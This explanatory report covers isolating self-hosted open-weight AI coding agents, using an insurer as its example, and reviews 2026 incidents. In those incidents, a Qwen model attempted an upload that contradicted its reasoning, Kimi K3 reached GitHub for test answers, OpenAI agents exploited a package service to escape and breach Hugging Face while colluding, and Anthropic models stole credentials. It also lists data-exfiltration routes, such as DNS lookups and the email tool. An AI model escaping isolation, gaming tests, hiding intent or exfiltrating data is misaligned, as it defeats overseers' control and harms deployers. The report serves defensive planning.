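Tests can't show that a downloaded model has no backdoor or that planted text will never take it over, so a deployer needs some protection that works however the model behaves. Whether data can leave a company's own servers depends on the controls around them, and each control prevents different things. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, writes in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that many companies assume their data can't leave if they run the weights on their own servers. Cohere disputes this, having seen a Qwen model try to upload a file from its test sandbox.

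Suppose an insurer uses an open-weight model as a coding agent. The agent runs on a rented single-tenant server and edits a copy of the insurer's claims software, and a programmer reviews each change before it goes live. A firewall refuses all outbound connections from the server except to three internal systems:

- a package mirror, which stores the software libraries that the agent may install;
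- the ticket system, where staff and customers report faults;
- an email tool, which the agent uses to tell people about its progress.

### What single-tenant hosting removes

Single-tenant hosting keeps other customers' programs off the insurer's machine. On a shared machine, a flaw in the software that separates customers could let one of them read another's data.

The model's developer no longer receives the prompts, because they go to the insurer's server instead. A company can also keep prompts from the developer without a dedicated machine. Together AI says it runs the DeepSeek and Qwen models it offers on its own infrastructure, and that their developers have no access to customers' requests. This is the host's own claim, but it is consistent with how open-weight models work, since a weights file can't send data on its own.

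The customer of such a service still has to trust the host, which may keep some data:

- Fireworks AI doesn't log prompts or answers for open models by default. It does record details such as the number of tokens, and it may hold parts of prompts in memory for several minutes so that it can reuse them. One of its APIs also retains conversations.
- Together AI's *Zero data retention* says that files uploaded for training or batch jobs stay on its systems until the customer deletes them.
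- On Amazon's Bedrock service, some models keep data for safety review even if the customer has turned storage off. AWS's *Data retention* tells customers who need a guarantee to set the retention mode to "none". Some developers also require Amazon to have people review customers' inputs and outputs, although the developers don't see them.

A company that rents a whole machine and runs its own inference server avoids most of these policies, because it doesn't send its prompts to the host's model service. But the host still controls the machine, and the host's administrators may be able to copy the disks, read the memory or change the network settings. If the insurer bought the hardware, its own administrators would have that power instead.

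### Checking the machine before sending data

Confidential computing is meant to protect data from the host as well. The processor runs the customer's software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory even the host's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a customer can check this environment from a distance, a process known as attestation:

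1. The customer decides which software should run and records its digital fingerprint.
2. When the environment starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs a report containing that fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The customer's checking program compares the two fingerprints. If they match, it releases the keys that unlock the data.

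The same protection can extend to the graphics chips that run the model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says each Blackwell chip contains a private signing key that is fixed during manufacture and that software can't read. The check usually happens once, when the system starts.

Attestation proves which software started, but it can't show that the software is safe. If the insurer approved a package that included a malicious file, the fingerprints would still match and the check would succeed. A check at start-up also can't detect an attacker taking over a program later. Confidential computing doesn't protect against hijacking by planted instructions, because the model reads them inside the protected environment just as it would anywhere else.

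The protection against the host also has a serious weakness to physical attacks. In 2025, researchers published two practical ones, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access to the machine inserts a small device between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way as long as the key stays the same. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. On some Intel systems, the attacker can even extract the key that signs the reports and use it to forge them.

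A proper fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one. Intel (2025) says its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. So confidential computing can still keep out a remote attacker or an administrator who only has software access, but not a technician who can open the machine and attach a device.

Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for the unique identifier in its processor. The customer could then check that a report came from a machine the organisation manages. This would add about five milliseconds to each check. The certificate stops an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre, but it doesn't stop a dishonest technician inside the data centre. The customer must therefore trust the host's physical security, even though confidential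 computing was meant to reduce the need for such trust.

The loss of speed from confidential computing can be small. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running on the same server with the protection on and off. Well-configured software lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Most of the avoidable loss came from the encrypted channel through which the processor sends work to the graphics chip. Each piece of work took 15.7 microseconds to submit instead of 3.45. In a test program that submitted about 181 pieces per step, each step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on. Bundling the pieces together reduced the slowdown to 4%.

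Asad and Grunseid also found high losses in jobs with long inputs and short outputs. These could include an agent sending the model a long history and getting back a short tool call. NVIDIA measured losses of only 1.0% to 3.6% when prompts were eight times as long as the answers, and up to 7.5% when they were equally long. Both sets of figures come from vendors, and neither test covered whether the protection works.

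The results also don't cover the largest open-weight models. Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight chips and about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes, leaving very little room for an agent's history. A company that spreads the model over several servers would have to measure the overhead itself.

### What blocked egress enforces

With blocked egress, a firewall checks the destination of each outbound connection against the allowlist and refuses the connection if the destination isn't listed. This is a long-standing security practice that the US standards agency NIST calls "deny by default, allow by exception". NIST's rule, reproduced on myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, covers both inbound and outbound traffic.

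The firewall blocks a forbidden connection whether the cause is a backdoor, a planted instruction or a mistake. This makes it a much stronger control than a refusal trained into the weights, which an attacker might get around by rewording the request.

The guarantee covers only traffic that passes through the firewall, and it is only as strict as the allowlist. Suppose the insurer permitted connections to a public file-storage service because the agent needed one file from it. An attacker could open an account with the same service and tell the agent to upload data there. If the firewall checks only the service's address, it can't distinguish the attacker's account from the one that holds the file.

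Data can also leave through name lookups, a route that is easier to miss. Before connecting to a website, a computer usually looks up the site's numerical address through a name server. An agent could put a stolen password into a made-up web address and look that address up. If the insurer's name server forwards the lookup, the password will reach whoever runs that address's domain, even if the firewall blocks the connection to the website.

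The package mirror can leak data in a similar way. Many mirrors fetch a requested package from the public internet if they don't already have it, which sends the package's name outside the company's network. The insurer should turn off automatic fetching and fill its mirror only with packages that staff have approved.

### Five events at the insurer

First, suppose the model's developer tries to collect the insurer's data. Self-hosting removes the easiest way, which is to read prompts sent to the developer's own API. The developer could still hide code in the Python files that come with the weights. When the insurer loads the model, that code would try to contact an outside server, and the firewall would block it. Confidential computing wouldn't help if the software the insurer approved included that code.

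An attacker posing as a customer might file a ticket with instructions for the agent to compress the claims software and upload it to a web address. If the model follows the instructions and the harness runs the command, the firewall blocks the connection and the code stays inside the network. However, the agent is still following the attacker's instructions and may try another route, so staff should stop the job and remove the ticket.

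The same instruction could instead tell the agent to email the code to the attacker. The agent's server connects only to the email tool, which is on the allowlist. The tool passes the message to the insurer's mail server, which can send mail outside the company because the rest of the company needs it to. The code therefore reaches the attacker through permitted connections. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that a compromised agent could use its tools as a hidden way to take data out. The ticket system creates the same risk if customers can read the agent's replies.

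The agent can also do damage without sending anything outside. Suppose a manager asks it to clear up duplicate tickets, and it deletes several hundred genuine complaints that only looked alike. This can happen without any attack on the insurer, over a permitted connection and through an account that has the right to delete records. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which someone asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

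Finally, the agent may write faulty code that passes review. Suppose it changes the page where customers check their claims, and the programmer misses a mistake that lets anyone see another customer's claim by altering a number in the web address. The new code then runs on the insurer's public website, which has to accept connections from the internet. The firewall around the agent can't protect the claims, because the faulty code is no longer behind it.

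Even careful review can regularly miss some of these mistakes. Suppose an agent made 100 changes a month and wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, as DeepSeek-R1 did on CrowdStrike's neutral tasks. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the flawed changes, about two would go live each month. Newer models may write safer code, and many flaws are minor, but stricter isolation wouldn't change how many go live.

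| Event | Single-tenant hosting | Confidential computing | Blocked egress | Other controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tries to collect data | Ends access through the developer's API | Doesn't stop it | Stops hidden connections | Review of files supplied with the weights |
| Planted instruction attempts a direct upload | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it | Alert to staff, who stop the job |
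| Planted instruction uses the email tool | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Fixed list of recipients, or human approval |
| Agent deletes internal records | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Account without deletion rights; backups for recovery |
| Faulty code passes review | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Automatic tests, and limits on the live system |

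Confidential computing protects against a host or another intruder reading the insurer's data on the machine. It stops none of these events, so it can't replace controls on what the agent does, but it is worth paying for if the insurer doesn't fully trust its host.

### Why the internal network matters too

A firewall at the edge of the company's network doesn't control connections between machines inside the network. If the insurer's agent can reach the payroll server or the customer database, it may be able to break in without contacting the internet. Breaking in used to require a skilled attacker, but some open-weight models can now carry out much of an attack.

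AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The network has about 20 machines in four separate parts. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent had to steal data from a protected internal database, which required exploring the network, stealing login details, exploiting flaws and moving from one machine to another.

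*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

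The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders or defensive software, the agent was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm, and the designers had built in a path to the database. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to do so and gives it initial access to the network.

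An outside attacker would have to find that initial access, but a company gives it to its own agent. It is more reassuring that someone has to direct the attack, since the insurer asks its agent to fix software. But a planted instruction could direct the agent to attack, and UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The agent in the test also had ready-made hacking tools, which the insurer's agent would have to write or obtain.

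K3 is no longer the strongest open-weight model. K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, so it would probably get further through the network.

The insurer should therefore apply the allowlist to internal connections too. NIST's rules call for control of traffic at "key internal managed interfaces" as well as at the outer boundary, according to FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services. The agent's server could then reach the mirror, the ticket system and the email tool, but not the payroll server or the backups.

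Dividing the network doesn't make an attack impossible. In the test, K3 once got through all four parts of the network. If the ticket system has a flaw that lets an attacker take it over, the agent could exploit the flaw to reach whatever the ticket system can reach. The insurer also needs to keep the permitted systems patched and limit their connections.

### Controls that fill the gaps

The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) reviews comments that companies and other groups sent to NIST. They most often recommended combining minimal permissions, isolation, and control of the agent while it runs. Some of these groups sell security products, and popularity doesn't prove that a method works. But the insurer's example supports the combination, since isolation alone doesn't address three of the five events.

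The insurer can begin with the agent's accounts. To fix faults, the agent only needs to read tickets and add comments, so its account shouldn't be able to delete tickets. If the ticket system enforces that limit, even a fully hijacked agent can't delete a ticket through its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends credentials that expire when a job ends and a fresh permission check for every request. In one of its examples, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission it received at start-up, and an attacker who has compromised an add-on uses that permission to reach customer accounts.

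The insurer can also keep real customer records off the server and have the agent test its code on invented ones. An attacker who found a way to get data off the server could then steal the source code but not anyone's medical history. This is one of the simplest protections, and it works against every route out of the server, including unknown ones.

Tools need limits of their own. The email tool could send messages only to five named employees and refuse attachments. The program that runs the tool should check the recipient, because the model might disregard an instruction not to email strangers. If the agent only needs to report that a ticket is finished, the tool could send a standard message in which the agent fills in just the ticket number.

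Some actions need a person's approval because the company can't undo them. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests requiring approval for sending data out of the network and for deleting critical records. It says the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If three of a job's 300 actions can't be reversed and each check takes 20 seconds, a person can check those three in one minute, whereas checking all 300 would take 100 minutes.

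The approver also needs to see the action itself, because a hijacked agent might describe deleting 4,000 tickets as "routine tidying". The ticket system should therefore show the number of records affected and a sample of them, without relying on the agent's description.

When these checks fail, backups let the insurer recover. Another guide, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), recommends backups that are recent, tested and protected from deletion. The guide covers internet-connected services, but this advice applies equally to an internal ticket system. If the agent's account can delete the backups, they offer little protection against the agent.

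The insurer also needs logs to find out what happened. They should record each tool call and refused connection, and the agent should be unable to change them. A refused connection is a useful warning, since a coding agent with three permitted destinations has little reason to contact a fourth. But harmless software can trigger refusals too. vLLM's automatic usage reports, for example, would produce 144 a day, so the insurer should turn these reports off to help staff notice the refusals that matter.

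The firewall should run outside the agent's server. If it ran on the same server, an agent that gained administrator rights there could change the firewall's rules. If the server is rented, the insurer must also keep the password for its cloud account away from the agent, because anyone with that password may be able to change the network settings from outside.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues for sandboxing agents in virtual machines instead of containers, according to the Technology Policy Institute. Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, and a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an attacker has another barrier to get through.

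The insurer has to test the block, because a firewall rule may not work as its author intended. A tester can run commands from inside the agent's sandbox and try to reach an outside server that the insurer controls. The test should cover ordinary web connections, direct connections to IP addresses, name lookups, the package mirror and the email tool. The tester should also check that each blocked attempt appears in the log.

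Testing the network block can prove more than testing the model. A language model may refuse a request 1,000 times and accept it the next time, while a firewall normally treats the same connection the same way until someone changes its settings. One connection attempt by each route is therefore good evidence of whether that route is blocked. The insurer should repeat the test after every change to the network, but it still won't learn about routes the tester didn't try.

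The live website needs separate protection from faulty code. Automated tests could check that one customer can't open another's claim, and the insurer could release each change to a small share of customers first. The website's own account should have access only to the records it needs. These are ordinary precautions for code written by people, but they matter more when an agent writes code faster than people can read it carefully.

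### What isolation costs

The insurer's agent can't search the web, so it can't look up how others fixed an unfamiliar error, and it may guess at how a new library works. The insurer can store copies of the documentation on an internal server, but someone has to choose them and keep them current. The insurer could instead offer a search tool that works through a controlled connection, but then the search terms would leave the company, and the results would bring in outside text that might contain planted instructions. Blocking the web removes most of the agent's usefulness for jobs that consist mainly of web research.

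Updates also arrive more slowly, because staff have to approve new packages and new versions of the model and inference server, then copy them to the mirror. A delay of a few days can protect the insurer from a malicious package if someone else discovers it first. But it also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, so urgent security fixes need a faster route.

The allowlist also needs regular updates. When the insurer moves its ticket system to a new address, the agent stops working until someone changes the list. Staff under pressure may then allow far more access than the agent needs. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that incomplete or outdated lists can give agents access they were never meant to have.

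These costs affect whether the agent is worth using. In the earlier example, where a task was worth $100, each attempt cost $20 and each failure did $1,000 of damage, the agent had to succeed about 93% of the time to break even. If the extra controls cost $5,000 a month and the agent attempts 1,000 tasks a month, each attempt costs $25. With the same damage per failure, the break-even rate would hardly change. But if limited accounts, approvals and backups reduced the average damage to $100, it would fall to 62.5%.

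The benefit depends on the kind of failure. If a failure only wastes an attempt, the same $5 raises the break-even rate from 20% to 25% and gains the insurer nothing. It makes sense to spend the most on controls where the agent can reach something valuable or do something irreversible. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six agencies, is more cautious and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The insurer could follow that advice by starting the agent on internal tools that hold no customer data and giving it the claims software only after the controls have worked there.

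## Incidents in which network isolation was put to the test

Blocking an agent's outbound connections should protect a company even when the agent misbehaves, and several incidents in 2026 tested this. In one, the network blocked the agent's connection and nothing got out. In others, agents reached the internet because people had left a connection open or because a service the agents were allowed to use had a flaw. All of these incidents happened during security tests, which differ in important ways from ordinary business use.

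### A Qwen model's attempted upload

On 26 October 2026, Cohere reported that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to contact a server in Beijing. The model came out in August, and people have downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cohere was running it on CTI-REALM, the benchmark that Garg and colleagues used to study message limits. The task was to write a rule for detecting attacks that download and run a malicious script.

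The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not call any tools, but then it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read the machine's name-lookup settings. Finally, it tried to upload a fixed test string to a storage server in Alibaba's cloud. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained nothing the model had found on the machine.

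*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes an upload that failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. It quotes Cohere's warning that on a developer's laptop, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, Qwen3.8 wrote a correct rule.

Cohere says this happened in fewer than one call in 100,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, a company whose agents make a million calls a day would see about ten attempts a day. The insurer described earlier, with 1,000 jobs a month and 300 calls per job, would see about three a month. These figures are rough, because Cohere has published only one such attempt. If it saw no others, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower than the measured one.

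A company would probably miss behaviour this rare in its own tests of the model. It would need about 300,000 test calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Cohere also tried to find out what had triggered the attempt. It gave the model the beginning of its earlier output and an unfinished command, and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to contact an internal address where cloud servers get temporary access keys. Cohere interprets this as an attempt to steal credentials, although the sandbox had none.

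When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a server on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. These increases are weak evidence of a hidden purpose, because a download command needs an address to be complete. Cornelißen adds that the 64 addresses the model produced included placeholders and some addresses belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, although an Alibaba server appeared most often.

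The internal address is worth blocking regardless of why the model chose it. A request for access keys may never pass through the firewall at the edge of the company's network, so a rule in that firewall might not stop it. Cornelißen recommends blocking the address separately for agents on cloud servers. In another of Cohere's tests, the model tried to give itself administrator rights after its container blocked a command, which is another reason to keep the firewall outside the agent's machine.

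#### Why the model did it

Cohere has a commercial interest in the result. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that the company sells models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider and competes with Qwen. In the same report, Cohere called on governments to set rules on where models come from. Alibaba had not responded to journalists' questions when the first accounts appeared.

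Cohere later published a record of the attempt and a program for repeating the follow-up test, which makes its account easier to check. But the record stops before the result of the upload. The program only has the model continue existing text from a point shortly before the web address, so it can't show how often the model would choose such an address without help. Cohere also hasn't published the same test on other models, so it's unclear whether Qwen is unusual.

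Critics have suggested two innocent explanations. One is that the model was testing its detection rule by imitating an attack. Franzen gives a good reason to doubt this. The rule was meant to catch a download followed by execution, but the model attempted an upload. The other explanation is that the model was repeating something it had learned in training. If Alibaba trained its agents in sandboxes that stored files on its own cloud, the model might occasionally produce the same kind of command elsewhere. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, called the report "overblown" and guessed that the behaviour was a training artifact. Cohere accepts that this is possible and says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

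A leftover from training seems more likely than espionage. The upload contained no information about the machine, and the storage location didn't exist when Franzen checked it. A deliberate backdoor would probably also activate only on a trigger instead of appearing at random in a security company's tests. Espionage is still possible, since a spy might first send a test string to see whether the route worked, and the storage location may have existed at the time of Cohere's test.

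The cause matters for deciding whether to trust Alibaba, but it hardly changes what a deployer should do, because an accidental upload of customer records is still a data leak. Companies also shouldn't rely on a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning, since in this case the model did the opposite of what it wrote there. Cohere discovered the attempt by looking at the tool calls that the sandbox had blocked.

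### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks in the summer of 2026. It ran the model in a sandbox built with Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

K3 explored the sandbox and found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It then downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the solutions, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). Researchers call this specification gaming, achieving the measured goal in a way that the person who set it did not intend.

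Frontier had expected the sandbox to prevent outside access, but an allowlist meant for maintenance permitted some name lookups and web connections, including to GitHub. K3 did not have to break any control to get out, and it did not attack GitHub or anyone else. The answers were public, as Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out.

The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the case as a hazard rather than an incident because it found no reports of actual harm. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) labels that classification as AI-generated, but it seems right. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier advised other testers to block network access by default, allow as few connections as possible, and check what the agent did as well as its final answer.

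Frontier and AISI disagree about where the fault lay. Frontier described the case as a leak in the sandbox. An AISI spokesperson called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect, for which AISI has published detailed guidance. AISI had no part in the test and says Inspect has no "inherent vulnerability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

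AISI is right that whoever runs a sandbox has to check its settings. A single attempt to open GitHub from inside the sandbox would have exposed the problem before the test began. But Frontier, a security company, misunderstood what its own environment allowed, and an ordinary business could easily make the same mistake. Such a business gets the sandbox software for free, as it does an open-weight model, and becomes responsible for running both safely.

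Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded more broadly that K3 lacks the guardrails of other models and that this makes it "a very good hacking model". The GitHub case is poor evidence of this, because downloading a public file takes little hacking skill and cheating on a test doesn't show willingness to break into a company. The simulated attacks run by UK AISI and CAISI are better evidence of both skill and willingness, since K3 attempted them but performed well below the newest closed models.

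A coding agent often has good reason to download software from GitHub. If K3 had been fixing an insurer's website, its user might have wanted it to find a public solution. But people can also upload files to GitHub, so putting it on a company's allowlist creates the same risk as allowing the public file-storage service in the insurer's example. It is safer for staff to copy the projects the agent needs to an internal server.

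The case also casts doubt on some benchmark scores. If an agent can download the answers, its score reflects flaws in the test environment more than the agent's ability. A company comparing models should ask whether the testers checked the agents' network activity, especially when one model does surprisingly well.

### OpenAI's agents and the package service

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. They were closed models, but they got out of their network isolation through a kind of service that many companies would also allow an open-weight agent to use.

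OpenAI was testing models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks on which GLM-5.3 later did much better than GLM-5.2. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) brings together both companies' accounts.

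OpenAI described the agents' environment as "highly isolated". Its network allowed them to install software packages through an internal service, which fetched packages from public collections and kept copies. The agents used a lot of computation looking for a way out and found a previously unknown flaw in this service. They exploited it, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.

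The agents then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. They broke in using stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took solutions from its production database. Hugging Face reported that the attackers collected cloud credentials and moved into several of its internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. They carried out many thousands of actions.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the break-in. It disclosed the incident on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI also told the maker of the package service about the flaw.

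This is the most serious of the cases for blocking egress, because the agents defeated a restriction that OpenAI had in place. The insurer in the earlier example also allowed its agent to reach a package mirror. An allowlist limits which programs an agent can contact, but each of those programs may have flaws that let the agent take it over, including undiscovered ones that updates can't protect against.

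The insurer can make such a takeover less useful to the agent. With automatic fetching turned off, the mirror doesn't need its own internet connection. A second firewall can stop the mirror from starting connections to other internal machines. An agent that took over the mirror would still have to find another way out. It could still tamper with packages, so other systems should check software from the same mirror before installing it.

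The insurer might also notice the attempt in time. OpenAI's agents searched for a long time before they got out, and a coding agent that keeps sending odd requests to a package mirror should worry whoever reads the logs. But the firewall doesn't refuse traffic to a permitted service, so an alert on refused connections alone could miss an attack on that service. The mirror therefore needs its own logs.

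#### What the agents wanted, and whether open-weight models could do it

By both OpenAI's and METR's accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. OpenAI first described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

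Some commentators suspected that OpenAI had exaggerated the story to make its models look powerful. Willison found the word "marketing" 81 times in one online discussion of the case. He rejects the theory because Hugging Face would have to be part of the deception too. His argument is convincing, since Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and described the attack before OpenAI admitted any connection to it.

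Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that many models could have done the same, and that closed models are at most a few months ahead of open-weight ones. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness to reproduce Anthropic's results in finding software flaws.

ExploitGym results support part of his argument. ExploitGym reported in May that GPT-5.5 solved 120 of 898 tasks and Claude Mythos Preview solved 157. GLM-5.3, released in August, solved 130 of 869. The time limits may have differed, but these results suggest that an open-weight model reached roughly the same level within a few months.

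However, Schneier goes too far in saying that lots of models could have carried out this attack. Aisle's result concerned finding flaws, but OpenAI's agents also had to exploit several of them in sequence across two companies' systems. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in the ExploitBench tests. OpenAI was also using more capable models than GPT-5.5. An open-weight model therefore probably couldn't have carried out the attack in July 2026, but a company planning for the next year or two should assume that one will be able to.

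### Anthropic's three incidents and a test with open internet

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own models and found three incidents in which the models had broken into real systems during routine security tests with an outside evaluator. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), a "misunderstanding" with the evaluator had left the models connected to the internet.

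The models took login details, planted malicious code in real software collections, and searched the internet for poorly protected systems. The connection was open, so they did not need to get past a network block. Anthropic disclosed the incidents in late July.

Axios treats the case as an avoidable human mistake, which is a fair description of the failure in network isolation. Two organisations worked on the same tests, and the internet connection stayed open because they misunderstood each other. The same can happen when a deployer rents machines from a host and each assumes the other has set up the firewall. Their contract should say who is responsible, but the deployer should still check for itself whether the machines can reach the internet.

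The mistake left a connection open, but that alone doesn't explain why a model would steal passwords. The models were doing security tests, so they may have treated real systems as part of the exercise. Clearer instructions about which systems belonged to the test might have helped, but a company that relies on instructions still depends on the model to follow them.

An incident at UK AISI also involved GitHub, but the institute says it had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, as was standard in its tests. It therefore doesn't consider the incident a sandbox escape. But it says it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

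Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks people have wrongly treated these cases as the same failure. As he told Scientific American, OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In all of these cases, nobody was monitoring the agents.

The distinction is useful because a different control would have helped in each case:

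| Case | What the network allowed | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at Cohere | No outside connections | The block itself, with a log of refused calls |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | GitHub, by mistake | A connection test from inside the sandbox |
| OpenAI's agents | A package service | Limits on what the package service can reach |
| Anthropic's models | The internet, by mistake | A connection test, and a clear agreement with the evaluator |
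| AISI's test | The internet, on purpose | Live monitoring, with someone able to stop the run |

A stricter firewall rule would have prevented Frontier's problem, but OpenAI's rule was already narrow. Monitoring would have been useful in every case, though it has to be quick enough to limit the damage. A review weeks later can establish what an agent did but can't undo the theft of passwords.

### From test incidents to business use

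The well-documented break-in at Hugging Face shows that an agent whose network access is limited to a package service can still get out, and it shows where the isolation failed. It doesn't show how often this happens, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of similar runs in which agents stayed inside.

Three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. This rate can mislead because a run with no internet connection couldn't have produced such an incident, however the model behaved. If only 1,000 of the runs had been connected, the rate among those would have been three in 1,000. A deployer would need the rate for runs with the same access, model and kind of task as its own.

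The cases also aren't a random sample. People are more likely to publish a dramatic failure than an uneventful month, and some of them have products to sell. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and Frontier sells security. A business whose agent leaks a file has an incentive to keep quiet.

An escape is more likely in security tests than in office work. Testers often ask an agent to attack something and give it large budgets. In OpenAI's and AISI's tests, they also removed safeguards that ordinary customers would have. An agent that processes invoices has less reason to look for flaws in its network, and less opportunity to find them if it uses a few hundred calls per job.

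UK AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The lack of reports from businesses is weak evidence that their agents behave better, because many companies don't keep the detailed records that testers do. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing past runs, which a company couldn't do without a record of its agents' connections.

One of these differences largely disappears for a self-hosted open-weight model, because a downloaded model comes without any filters, whereas OpenAI and AISI had to switch filters off for their tests. Cohere's and Frontier's tests are closer to business use in this respect, since companies can run the same models in the same way.

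A company's agent may also have access to more than an agent in a test. Cohere's sandbox held no live credentials for Qwen to find, but a company might give the same model access to its source code and customer records. A single successful upload could then do far more damage, even if such attempts are rarer in ordinary work.
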